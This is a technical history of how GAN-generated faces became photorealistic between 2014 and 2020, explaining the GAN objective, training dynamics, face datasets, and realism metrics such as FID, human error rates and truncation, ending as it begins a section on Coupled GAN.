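# How GAN-generated faces became photorealistic, 2014 to 2020, and what that says about the leap of 2022

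## What is a GAN, and what is claimed about its progress on faces?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning method for making new images that resemble a collection of photographs. It pairs a neural network that produces images with a second that estimates whether an image is a real photograph or was made by the first. Ian Goodfellow, who had just handed in his doctoral thesis at the Université de Montréal, devised the method in 2014 and published it with seven co-authors.

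Faces became the showcase for GANs. The first GAN-generated faces were small, crude and black-and-white. By 2020 StyleGAN2, a GAN from the chipmaker Nvidia, was producing high-definition color portraits of people who do not exist. In 2022, text-to-image models such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen could draw almost any subject from a written request. How much of that advance was in realism depends partly on what GANs could already do, and faces provide the longest record of that.

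### The generator and the discriminator

The hard part of generating images is scoring them. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Image and Video Synthesis*, asked how to describe "felineness" mathematically so that a program could score pictures of cats. A GAN learns the scoring rule from examples, using one network to make images and another to score them. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the first network to counterfeiters and the second to the police, because each has to improve as the other gets better.

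The generator, written G, is the network that makes images. It takes a latent code, z, which is a list of random numbers (a hundred or a few hundred in most of the face models below), and produces an image, G(z). A different code gives a different image, and gradually changing one code into another turns one face smoothly into the next.

The scoring network is the discriminator, D. It takes an image x and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is a photograph from the training set. Goodfellow and his co-authors put the contest into one formula:

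$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average. The first term is an average over real photographs, and it rises as the discriminator scores them closer to 1. The second is an average over generated images, and it rises as their scores approach 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) calls this a zero-sum game, because the generator's loss is the discriminator's loss with the sign reversed.

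For example, if the discriminator gives every photograph 0.9 and every generated image 0.1, V is log 0.9 + log 0.9, or about −0.21. If it cannot tell the two apart and gives every image 0.5, V drops to −log 4, or about −1.39.

That second figure is the floor. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator scores an image by how common it is among photographs relative to photographs and generated images together:

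$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Here p_g is the distribution of generated images. With this discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two distributions and is zero only when they match. The generator therefore does best when it reproduces the distribution of the photographs exactly, and the discriminator then does no better than chance on any image. At that point, human viewers in a test where half the images are real would also have an error rate of 50%.

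### One training step

In practice nobody can solve the formula outright. Training approaches a solution in small alternating steps, each of which goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of random latent codes, run them through the generator, and put the resulting images beside an equal number of photographs.
2. Score all of them with the discriminator. Work out how each of its internal weights affected V, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that raises V.
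3. Draw a fresh batch of codes, generate new images and score them with the updated discriminator.
4. Trace the effect of those scores back through the discriminator, leaving its weights alone this time, and into the generator. Shift the generator's weights slightly so that its images would score higher.

Then the loop starts again. Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator once for each generator update, the option that needs the least computation. The generator never receives a photograph, so all its information about real faces comes through the discriminator.

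Step 4 usually departs from the formula in one way. Early in training, the generated images are so poor that the discriminator scores them near 0, where log(1 − D) is almost flat, so the generator gets very little signal. The 2014 paper therefore suggested maximizing log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point. When an image scores 0.01, the signal reaching the discriminator's final raw score is 99 times stronger under the second rule.

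The proof that this training ends in perfect imitation assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every round. Real training meets neither condition, and the two networks are hard to keep in balance. If the generator gets too far ahead of the discriminator, it can map many different codes to the same image, a failure now known as mode collapse. Liu and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which the discriminator becomes too strong and makes the generator numerically unstable. On the night Goodfellow proposed the idea, his fellow students told him that training one network was hard enough without a second inside the loop. In *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, an interview with Bauman (2025), he called the objection fair and said it was a large part of why simpler methods later overtook GANs.

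### Goodfellow's five faces

On January 15, 2019, Goodfellow posted a row of five generated faces on Twitter with the caption "4.5 years of GAN progress on face generation" and links to five papers. Mathpix's *Generative Adversarial Networks*, an online introduction to the field, reproduces the text of the post. The row of faces has since become a standard illustration of progress in AI.

The first link is to the 2014 paper itself. The second is to *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015), which introduced a more stable design called DCGAN. The third is to *Coupled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Liu and Tuzel, 2016), which presented CoGAN, a system of paired GANs trained to produce matching images. The last two are to papers from Nvidia. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability,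 and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) introduced Progressive GAN, and *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN.

These models learned from different photographs. Four face datasets and three general ones come up repeatedly in the GAN literature:

- Toronto Face Database: small black-and-white pictures of faces, released in 2010.
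- CelebA: 202,599 photographs of celebrities, by the count in *Triangle Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses".
- CelebA-HQ: a higher-quality version of 30,000 CelebA photographs at 1024×1024 pixels, which the Progressive GAN team made for its own experiments.
- FFHQ (Flickr-Faces-HQ): 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr, more varied than CelebA-HQ, which the StyleGAN team assembled.
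- LSUN: a very large collection of scenes and objects sorted by category, with a little over 3 million pictures of bedrooms alone.
- CIFAR-10: color thumbnails of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, among them airplanes, frogs and trucks.
- ImageNet: photographs of objects and animals sorted by class. The version in common use has 1,000 classes.

Radford and his co-authors built their own collection of faces. They searched the web for images using people's names, ran a face detector on the results and kept about 350,000 crops.

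| Paper posted | Model | Training faces | Generated image, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Original GAN | Toronto Face Database | Size not stated in the paper |
| November 2015 | DCGAN | About 350,000 crops from web searches | 64×64 (stated for its bedroom model) |
| June 2016 | CoGAN | CelebA | 128×128 |
| October 2017 | Progressive GAN | CelebA-HQ | 1024×1024 |
| December 2018 | StyleGAN | CelebA-HQ and FFHQ | 1024×1024 |

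The 4.5 years in the caption are the 54 months from the first paper to the last. The papers are unevenly spaced, with gaps of 17, 7, 16 and 14 months. The faces also increase unevenly in size, and the fourth has 64 times as many pixels as the third.

Because the datasets changed, the row doesn't measure only improvements in method. A generated face can also look better because the training photographs were better. Karras and his co-authors saw the influence of the photographs with ordinary CelebA, where some outputs were jagged or blurred because the model had learned to copy those flaws from the training pictures.

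The papers also had different aims. Radford and colleagues mainly wanted a network whose internal features would help classify images. Liu and Tuzel wanted to generate pairs of images, such as the same face with and without glasses. Neither team mainly aimed to make the most convincing single portrait.

The row gives a quick impression of five years' work but provides little data, because it shows only one chosen face per paper. The 2014 paper stated that its printed samples were random draws, but a single picture cannot show how often a model fails or how much its faces vary. A generator with severe mode collapse could still produce one good portrait.

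### One subject, many classes, any subject

All five entries come from narrow-domain models, which produce only the one kind of subject chosen by the person training them. StyleGAN trained on FFHQ makes portraits, and generating bedrooms requires training a separate copy on pictures of bedrooms.

A narrow range of images is easier for a GAN to model than a broad one. In *Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks*, Odena (2019) reported that researchers commonly thought CelebA, a dataset of faces, was easier to model than ImageNet or CIFAR-10 because its images are "extremely regular". Results at the time were consistent with this view, as the best images from models trained on CelebA were substantially more convincing than the best from models trained on ImageNet.

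A class-conditional model can generate images of many subjects with one network. Goodfellow and his co-authors had already outlined the idea in 2014, suggesting that both the generator and the discriminator receive a label alongside their usual inputs. The best-known example is BigGAN, which Brock and colleagues trained on ImageNet. It can generate images of dogs, butterflies or burgers, but only from the fixed list of classes in its training data. A blog review of the BigGAN paper, *Large scale GAN training for high fidelity natural image synthesis* (2019), describes a companion post in which Goodfellow set out two years of progress on this kind of model. The reviewer considered the problem "much harder" than generating a single type of image and expected less impressive pictures.

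Text-conditioned open-domain models have no such list. The user can describe any image in words, and a single model tries to generate it. One example is Imagen, a diffusion model that Google presented in 2022. Unlike a GAN, a diffusion model forms an image by removing noise step by step.

The range of subjects a GAN can generate is separate from whether text can control it. BigGAN, for example, could generate a wide range of subjects but took no text input. Text input for GANs dates back to at least *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016), six years before Imagen. GANs played only a small part in the era of text prompts, as Goodfellow acknowledged to Bauman.

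### The claim

The claim under test has two parts:

1. Photorealism on faces rose smoothly in the years before 2022.
2. The advance of 2022 lay mainly in generality and text conditioning: one model could now draw nearly anything on request.

Photorealism here means how hard it is for people to tell generated images from photographs. The definition leaves out beauty, usefulness, and whether an image matches its prompt.

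Both parts of the claim have appeared in print, though not in quite this form. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), an essay on AI forecasting, used GAN faces as an example of fast but continuous progress, with no project far ahead of the one before. Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022) makes nearly the whole claim. In it, Max Roser added four later papers to the same five, making a series of nine images that ends with Imagen. He wrote that by 2017 AI systems could generate images "hard to differentiate from photographs", and that newer models then went beyond faces to "almost any prompt". His example of a difficult prompt describes a Pomeranian in a crown on the king's throne, with two tiger soldiers standing beside it.

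Roser did not say that realism had stopped improving after 2017, so the second part of the claim goes further than he did.

A discontinuity would count against the first part. It is a sudden advance, on some stated measure, equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. The choice of measure matters a lot because pixel counts, automatic scores and human judgments may not jump at the same time.

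Testing the second part requires showing the same viewers StyleGAN2 portraits from 2020 and portraits from a 2022 text-to-image model. If the newer faces passed as photographs far more often, realism would have been a large part of the 2022 advance after all. One practical obstacle is that the newest systems of 2022 often did not let users generate human faces, to prevent abuse, as Roser mentions in a footnote.

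## How is the realism of generated images measured?

The most direct way to measure photorealism is to mix generated images with photographs and ask people which are which. This is slow and expensive for a team that trains hundreds of versions of a model, and it is hard to repeat exactly. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, attributed the difficulty of repeating it to small differences between studies in screen design, pay and timing.

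Most GAN research relies on automatic scores. The standard one is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares a set of generated images with a set of photographs. Lower scores are better, but FID depends on variety as well as realism, so a lower score does not always mean more convincing faces.

### The human error rate

*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) sets out a standard form of the human test. Each viewer sees 50 generated images and 50 photographs, with no time limit, and labels each one real or fake. The human error rate is the share of labels that are wrong, so random guessing gives a rate of about 50%.

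An error rate above 50% means that generated images pass as real more often than photographs do. Suppose viewers accept 30 of the 50 generated images as real, but only 25 of the 50 photographs. They made 30 mistakes on the generated images and 25 on the photographs, so the error rate is 55%.

The total can mislead on its own, because a viewer who labels everything real also scores 50% while missing every fake. Zhou and colleagues therefore report the errors on fakes and on photographs separately.

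The rate also depends on which photographs are in the test. Small or low-quality photographs look less real, which makes them easier to imitate. A method that fools people with 64×64 thumbnails may still fail to fool them at 1024×1024.

### How FID works

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, a paper mainly about making GAN training more stable. The calculation has four steps:

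1. Collect the training photographs and generate 50,000 images. Resize them all to 299×299 pixels.
2. Run every image through Inception-v3, a network that classifies photographs into ImageNet's categories. Ignore its final answer and keep the 2,048 numbers it computes just beforehand. These are the image's features.
3. For each set of images, work out the average of every feature and a covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. These define a Gaussian, a bell curve extended to 2,048 dimensions.
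4. Calculate the distance between the two Gaussians.

The formula for the last step is:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}(\Sigma_g) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma_r) - 2\,\text{Tr}\big(\sqrt{\Sigma_g \Sigma_r}\big)$$

Here μ is the average of the features and Σ is their covariance matrix, with r for real images and g for generated ones. Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The first term grows as the averages move apart, and the rest grows as the patterns of variation diverge.

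With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in spreads, where spread is the standard deviation σ:

$$\text{FID} = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

Suppose the real images have mean 0 and spread 1, and the generated ones have mean 1 and spread 0.5. The FID is then 1² + 0.5² = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

Now suppose a generator gets the mean right but has a spread of 0.2 instead of 1. Its images all lie close to the average photograph, and each may look excellent, but its FID is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. A generator with the correct spread and a mean that is off by 0.5 would score 0.25, even if a visible flaw in every image caused the error. FID therefore rises when variety is missing, which helps to reveal mode collapse.

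Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging a set of CelebA photographs in six ways: adding noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, or black and white specks, or replacing some faces with ImageNet pictures. Each time, FID rose steadily as the damage increased. The Inception Score, an older measure that doesn't compare generated images with real photographs, changed erratically.

FID can also miss differences between real and generated images, because it uses only means and covariances. Suppose half the generated images had a feature value of −1 and the other half had +1, giving a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If the real images' values followed a bell curve with the same mean and spread, the FID would be 0 despite the different distributions. *MIND* (2026), which proposes an alternative score, lists this among FID's drawbacks.

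### Precision and recall

A single number cannot show whether a generator is failing on quality or on variety. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) therefore proposed measuring the two separately. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, returned to the simpler, classic definitions:

- Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real photographs.
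- Recall is the share of real photographs that fall within the range of generated images.

To map the range of the photographs, they used another classifier, VGG-16, to turn 50,000 of them into points in feature space. Around each point they drew a sphere just large enough to reach its third-nearest neighbor. A generated image counts toward precision if it lands inside any of these spheres. For recall, they drew the spheres around 50,000 generated images instead and counted the photographs that landed inside.

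A generator that produced the same flawless portrait every time would have perfect precision and almost no recall. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019), which presented StyleGAN2, reports that the original StyleGAN had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.40 on FFHQ. As measured by recall, about 60% of the training photographs lay outside the range of what it generated.

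### Truncation

Truncation improves the average image by avoiding unusual latent codes. Generators tend to do badly on kinds of images that are rare in the training set. Codes near the average usually give more ordinary images with fewer faults. Truncation changes only which codes go into a finished generator, so it requires no retraining.

*Large scale GAN training for high fidelity natural image synthesis*, the BigGAN paper, named this the "truncation trick". Its version redraws any number in the latent code that exceeds a chosen threshold. StyleGAN first converts the latent code z into a second code, w, and then moves w toward the average:

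$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

Here w̄ is the average code, and ψ sets how far each code is pulled toward it. A ψ of 1 leaves the code unchanged. At 0.7, the code keeps 70% of its distance from the average, and at 0, every code gives the same average face.

The loss of variety raises FID. In the one-feature example, a generator that matches the photographs perfectly has mean 0 and spread 1, so its FID is 0. If truncation at 0.7 shrinks the spread to 0.7, the FID rises to 0.09, even though each image is as good as before or better.

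The effect can be much larger in practice. When Zhou and colleagues applied truncation to StyleGAN's FFHQ faces, people's error rate in telling real faces from generated ones rose from 19.0% to 27.6%, while FID worsened from 4.4 to 13.8. Light truncation can improve both measures. As truncation increased, BigGAN's FID improved at first, then worsened sharply as variety disappeared.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed how heavily FID weights variety by comparing four StyleGAN setups:

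| Setup | Appearance of the faces | FID |
|---|---|---|
| A | High quality, but very similar to one another | Poor |
| B | Good quality, with more variety | About the same as D |
| C | Still more variety, with some distorted faces | Clearly the best |
| D | Varied, but nearly all of low quality | About the same as B |

It is hard to think of a use for which D would be as good as B. The researchers described practically all of D's images as broken.

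Truncation also makes GAN papers harder to interpret. Karras and colleagues calculated all of StyleGAN's FIDs without truncation but used it for the sheet of sample faces in the paper, so those faces are cleaner and less varied than the ones they scored.

### When two scores are comparable

Two FIDs are comparable only if the researchers used the same:

- dataset of real photographs;
- image resolution;
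- number of images;
- feature network;
- methods of resizing and compressing images;
- truncation setting.

The number of images matters because each covariance matrix contains about 2.1 million distinct values. MIND notes that estimating a matrix properly takes at least about 2,048 images, and the usual number is 50,000.

The scale of the scores depends on the feature network. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) scored one StyleGAN2 model's FFHQ faces with four networks, and got 5.30 with the standard Inception-v3, 6.11 with ResNet-50, 2.76 with CLIP and 1.42 with SwAV.

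Resizing is a particular problem for large faces. Shrinking a 1024×1024 portrait to 299×299 leaves less than a tenth of its pixels, so much of the fine detail never reaches the classifier. Parmar and colleagues found that common FID programs also shrank images badly, making hair and glasses look jagged. Compression can also distort scores. If the training photographs are JPEGs, saving the generated images as JPEGs can lower the FID without any change to the generator.

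A model's FID also depends partly on chance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw StyleGAN's FID vary by up to 14% in either direction between consecutive training iterations, and the StyleGAN paper reports the lowest value reached during training. A gap of a few percent between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Why CelebA and FFHQ scores don't belong on one curve

FID measures distance in absolute units, regardless of how varied the photographs are. Suppose one dataset has a spread of 1 and a generator captures half of it. The FID is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. If another dataset has a spread of 2 and the generator again captures half, the FID is (2 − 1)² = 1, which is four times worse even though the generator has done equally well in proportion.

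Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that BigGAN's pictures of lemons and broccoli had quite good FID even though their recall was very low, meaning the model missed much of the variety in the real images. FID was good because neither subject varies much.

FFHQ varies more than CelebA-HQ in age, ethnicity, background and accessories. Published scores for the face datasets show the effect of mixing them. WGAN-GP, in the table below, is a variant of GAN training with a different loss formula.

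| Model | Photographs | FID | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | CelebA | 12.5 | Heusel and colleagues |
| WGAN-GP | CelebA | 3 | Heusel and colleagues |
| Progressive GAN | CelebA at 64×64 | 2.5 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Progressive GAN | CelebA-HQ at 1024×1024 | 7.79 | Karras and colleagues |
| Progressive GAN | FFHQ at 1024×1024 | 8.04 | Karras and colleagues |
| StyleGAN | CelebA-HQ at 1024×1024 | 5.17 | Karras and colleagues |
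| StyleGAN | FFHQ at 1024×1024 | 4.40 | Karras and colleagues |

Comparing realism scores makes more sense within one dataset, because the scores depend on the photographs and their size. Progressive GAN's scores alone range from 2.5 to 8.04, where lower is better. Plotting the WGAN-GP score of 3 from 2017 and StyleGAN's 4.40 from 2018 on one curve would therefore wrongly suggest that generated faces had become worse. When both models are scored on the same dataset, StyleGAN beats Progressive GAN on CelebA-HQ and on FFHQ.

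Scores from different teams may not be comparable, even on the same dataset. Zhou and colleagues gave WGAN-GP a score of 43.6 on CelebA, while Heusel's team reported 3. The safest comparisons come from a single team that scores all the models in the same way.

### What the classifier misses

Generators with nearly identical scores can produce images of different quality. Karras and colleagues compared two generators of cat pictures, the original StyleGAN and an early training snapshot of StyleGAN2. Both had an FID of 8.53, and they had similar precision (0.64 for StyleGAN and 0.62 for StyleGAN2) and recall (0.28 and 0.29), but StyleGAN2 produced cat-shaped objects noticeably more often. In a similar pair trained on cars, both models had an FID of 3.27, and StyleGAN2 again produced recognizable shapes more often. Perceptual path length, which measures how smoothly images change with the latent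 code, differed between the models in both pairs.

The team suspected the classifiers, because networks trained on ImageNet rely much more on texture than on shape, while people rely heavily on shape. A badly formed animal with convincing fur could therefore have features close to those of a real cat. Precision and recall would share this weakness, because VGG-16 was also trained on ImageNet. The explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by repeating the comparison with a network that relies on shape.

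*Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) gives a somewhat different account, in which training for recognition teaches a network to disregard changes in texture, sharpness and local coherence that people notice, because a blurry picture of a cat still has to be classified as a cat. The two accounts may be compatible despite their apparent conflict over texture, since a classifier could use fur to identify a cat and still be insensitive to whether the fur is sharp.

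FID has a particular problem with faces, because ImageNet has no category for "person" or "face". When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of StyleGAN2's portraits most influenced FID, those parts were typically outside the face and often matched the location of an object the classifier had picked out, such as a seat belt or a bow tie.

The same team then lowered FID without changing the generator. They recorded the classifier's top label for each image and discarded generated faces until the mix of labels matched that of the photographs. On FFHQ this cut FID by 11%, from 5.30 to 4.70. When they measured the same selection with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures to captions, the score fell only from 2.76 to 2.74. FID can therefore improve by 11% when labels such as "seat belt" and "bow tie" are better balanced, even if the faces are no more realistic.

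Very low scores are especially hard to interpret. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports that real ImageNet photographs held back from training score 1.68 against the training photographs. Many recent generators score around or below 1.5, yet people can still clearly tell their images from real ones.

FID remains useful for comparing models on the same dataset with the same procedure, particularly when their scores differ widely. It detects noise, blur and missing variety, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues could calculate it for 50,000 images in about four minutes on one graphics processor. MIND still called it the de facto standard in 2026. For faces, it can help show how much Nvidia's successive models improved on FFHQ. It cannot be converted into the share of people who would mistake a generated portrait for a photograph, and Zhou and colleagues found no correlation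 between the two in their tests on faces.

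## Why were the first GAN faces small and crude?

The first GAN faces were small because the training pictures were small. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained their 2014 networks on handwritten digits, the color thumbnails of CIFAR-10 and the Toronto Face Database. The face pictures are grayscale and about the size of a desktop icon, at 48×48 pixels (*Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision*, 2025).

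FID did not exist yet, so Goodfellow and colleagues scored the faces with a method called a Parzen window. It places a small bell curve around each generated image, adds the curves together, and calculates how much probability the total gives to real pictures held back from training. Higher scores are better. The GAN scored 2,057 on faces, while three older methods scored 1,890, 1,909 and 2,110, which puts the GAN within the margin of error of the best. The team warned that the method has high variance and works poorly on data with many dimensions, such as images. They claimed only that their pictures were "at least competitive" with those from the better existing methods.

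### Blur and noise

The word "blurry", often applied to early GAN faces, better describes those made by a rival method, the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has one network that compresses each photograph into a code and another, the decoder, that rebuilds the photograph from the code. In the usual version, the decoder learns to minimize the squared difference between its pixels and the original's.

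Compression loses information, so several different photographs can lead to the same code. Suppose a pixel beside the cheek is black (0) in one such photograph, where hair covers it, and white (1) in another. If the decoder picks black, its squared error is 0 for one photograph and 1 for the other, an average of 0.5. If it picks mid-gray, the error is 0.25 for both. Gray is therefore the better answer, although neither photograph has a gray pixel there. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the general result, in which the best output for a code z is the average of all the images x that could have produced it:

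$$\mu^*(z) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid z]$$

An average of many faces has soft edges and no separate strands of hair. Fine detail also contributes little to the squared error, because most of the variation in natural images is in broad areas of light and dark, as *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (2023) points out.

A GAN has no such incentive to average. If real photographs never have a gray smear beside the cheek, the discriminator can learn to treat the smear as a sign of a fake. This is probably only part of why GAN images are sharper than a VAE's. Many researchers, including Goodfellow, once thought the reason was that GANs minimize a different distance between distributions than VAEs do. His *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* withdrew that explanation because GANs trained to minimize the VAE's kind of distance also made sharp images. It concluded that the reason was "not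 entirely clear". *Towards Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models* (2017) attributes the blur to the VAE's simple bell-curve decoder.

In 2015, Radford and colleagues called the 2014 GAN images "noisy and incomprehensible" and VAE samples blurry.

### Training that goes in circles

Most neural networks learn by going downhill on a single measure of error. A GAN has two networks with opposed goals, and a step that helps one can undo the progress of the other. The tutorial illustrates this with a game in which one player controls x and tries to make the product xy small, while the other controls y and tries to make it large. The balance point is x = y = 0. If both players continuously follow their own slope, they move like this:

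$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x$$

The rate of change of x² + y² is then 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so the players circle the balance point at a fixed distance and never reach it. With finite steps, they drift slowly outward. Real GANs often behave similarly, shifting from one kind of image to another without settling.

Mode collapse can be part of such a cycle. If the discriminator currently gives its highest scores to smiling blond women, the generator can raise its score by turning every code into a picture of one. The discriminator then learns to reject that face, and the generator switches to another. In a toy experiment that Goodfellow reproduces, the training data formed several clusters, and the generator produced one cluster at a time, switching to another as the discriminator learned to reject it.

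Generators rarely collapse completely in practice, but partial collapse is common and produces many images with the same colors or textures, or several views of the same dog.

### Gradients that stop helping

The generator improves by following a gradient, which measures how the discriminator's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. That gradient can stop being useful when the discriminator is too good. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explained why this happens so easily.

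A 64×64 color image consists of 12,288 numbers, so it is one point in a space of 12,288 dimensions. A generator that starts from a code of 100 numbers can reach only a thin sheet in that space, with at most 100 dimensions. Photographs of faces probably lie close to a thin sheet too, since most arrangements of pixels look nothing like a face. Two such sheets hardly ever overlap, so a discriminator can separate them perfectly, giving 1 everywhere on and around the photographs and 0 everywhere on and around the generated images. Changing a generated image slightly then leaves its score at 0, so the score provides no information about how to improve the generator.

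The GAN formula has the same problem because the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum, log 2, whether the sheets of real and generated images almost touch or are far apart. A generator could go from static to nearly perfect faces without any change in the divergence it is supposed to reduce. New losses in 2017 were based on the Wasserstein distance, which shrinks gradually as the sheets approach each other.

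Arjovsky and Bottou tested the theory on DCGAN, the 2015 design described below. They trained it for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator. The new discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 updates, and its error fell quickly to zero even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images looked remarkably good. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank rapidly, in one case by a factor of about 100,000 within 4,000 discriminator updates.

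They then tried the alternative that the 2014 paper had suggested, maximizing log D(G(z)). The gradient grew and became erratic, except when the generator had already converged, and following it made the images noticeably worse. This counts against Goodfellow's tutorial, in which he recommended this loss and saw no harm in letting the discriminator overpower the generator as long as the gradient didn't vanish.

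Higher resolution makes the problem worse. A 128×128 color image has 49,152 numbers and a 1024×1024 one has more than 3 million, but the generator's code may still have only a few hundred. *Kernel-Guided Training of Implicit Generative Models with Stability Guarantees* (2019) compares this to three-dimensional space, where two lines are easier to separate than two planes because randomly placed lines almost always miss each other, while planes almost always cross.

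Larger images also show more detail, which makes generated faces easier to detect. A discriminator could reject a 1024×1024 face because of its hair alone, whereas individual hairs are invisible at 48×48 pixels. Karras and colleagues gave this ease of detection as a main reason why high-resolution GANs were difficult. They also noted that large images take up more memory, so each training step has to use fewer of them, which makes training less stable.

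### LAPGAN's pyramid

Early attempts to build larger GANs failed often enough that one team stopped trying to generate the whole image at once. Denton, Chintala and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks*, introduced LAPGAN, which starts with a tiny image and adds detail in stages. To make a 64×64 picture:

1. A generator turns a random code into an 8×8 image.
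2. The program enlarges this smoothly to 16×16, which leaves it blurry.
3. Another generator takes the blurry image and a new random code, and produces the missing detail, such as edges and texture.
4. The program adds the detail to the blurry image.
5. Separate generators repeat the process at 32×32 and 64×64.

In symbols, the image at level k is:

$$I_k = u(I_{k+1}) + G_k\big(z_k,\; u(I_{k+1})\big)$$

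Here u enlarges the smaller image from the level before, and G_k is that level's generator. Each generator has its own discriminator, which scores how real the added detail looks for that particular blurry image. Adding detail to a blurry image is much easier than producing a whole scene from random numbers.

LAPGAN's levels train separately, on shrunken photographs, and no discriminator compares a finished picture with a real one. Flaws from one level can pass to the next. Radford and colleagues found that objects in its images looked "wobbly", which they blamed on noise from chaining several models.

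Denton's team ran an early test of GAN images on human viewers, using CIFAR-10 objects rather than faces. Fifteen volunteers first looked at examples of real images. They then saw one picture at a time, each shown for 50 to 2,000 milliseconds and followed by a gray mask, and clicked to say whether it was real or generated. The team collected about 10,000 answers.

| Images | Share that volunteers judged real |
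|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 photographs | Over 90% |
| LAPGAN trained with class labels | About 40% |
| Standard GAN, as in 2014 | 10% or less |

The improvement over the standard GAN is large, but these figures cover each type of image separately, so they are not overall human error rates. If half the pictures had been real and half had come from the best LAPGAN, viewers would have misjudged about 25% of them or less. The images were also tiny, and viewers had at most two seconds to look at each one.

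LAPGAN produced larger pictures, but its published 64×64 images of towers, bedrooms and churches started from real photographs shrunk to 4×4 pixels, so their broad layout came from the photographs.

### DCGAN's design rules

DCGAN followed five months later and returned to a single generator that makes the whole image in one pass. The generator in the 2014 paper was mainly a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Connecting 1,000 units to a 64×64 color image this way takes about 12 million weights, and what the layer learns about an edge in one corner doesn't carry over to another corner.

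A convolutional layer slides the same small filter across the whole image, so it can reuse a pattern anywhere. Other researchers had tried convolutional GANs without much success. Radford and colleagues tested many designs and settled on these rules:

- **Learned resizing.** Convolutional layers do all the enlarging and shrinking, in place of fixed rules such as keeping the largest value in each block. The 64×64 generator turns 100 random numbers into a small grid of features and then doubles the grid's width four times.
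- **No fully connected hidden layers.** The convolutional features connect directly to the input and output.
- **Batch normalization.** Most layers rescale each unit's values to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the current batch of images. Without this, deep generators failed to start learning and collapsed to a single output. Applying it to every layer made training oscillate, so the generator's last layer and the discriminator's first go without.
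- **Different activation functions.** The generator's hidden layers replace negative values with zero. The discriminator's layers keep a fifth of each negative value, which worked well at higher resolutions.

The training settings mattered too. Training oscillated with the usual momentum of 0.9, which carries much of each update over into the next, and lowering the momentum to 0.5 helped. The rules came from trial and error, and no theory predicted them.

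The bedrooms were the paper's main demonstration of image quality. To reduce the risk that the generator would memorize its training pictures, the team removed about 275,000 near-duplicates. After five passes through the data, the generated bedrooms still had faults, including the same noisy texture on the baseboards of several beds.

The researchers showed that they could do a kind of arithmetic on the latent codes for faces. They took the average code for men with glasses, subtracted the average for men without glasses, and added the average for women without glasses. The resulting code produced an image of a woman with glasses. Each average came from three images because single examples gave unstable results. The researchers also found a direction in the latent space that turned a face from left to right. The generator had therefore learned something about how faces vary, but the paper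 reports no human test or automatic score of the faces' realism.

DCGAN was still somewhat unstable, and some of its filters occasionally collapsed into a single oscillating pattern during longer training. Even so, most GANs were at least loosely based on it by late 2016, according to Goodfellow's tutorial.

### Coupled GAN's larger faces

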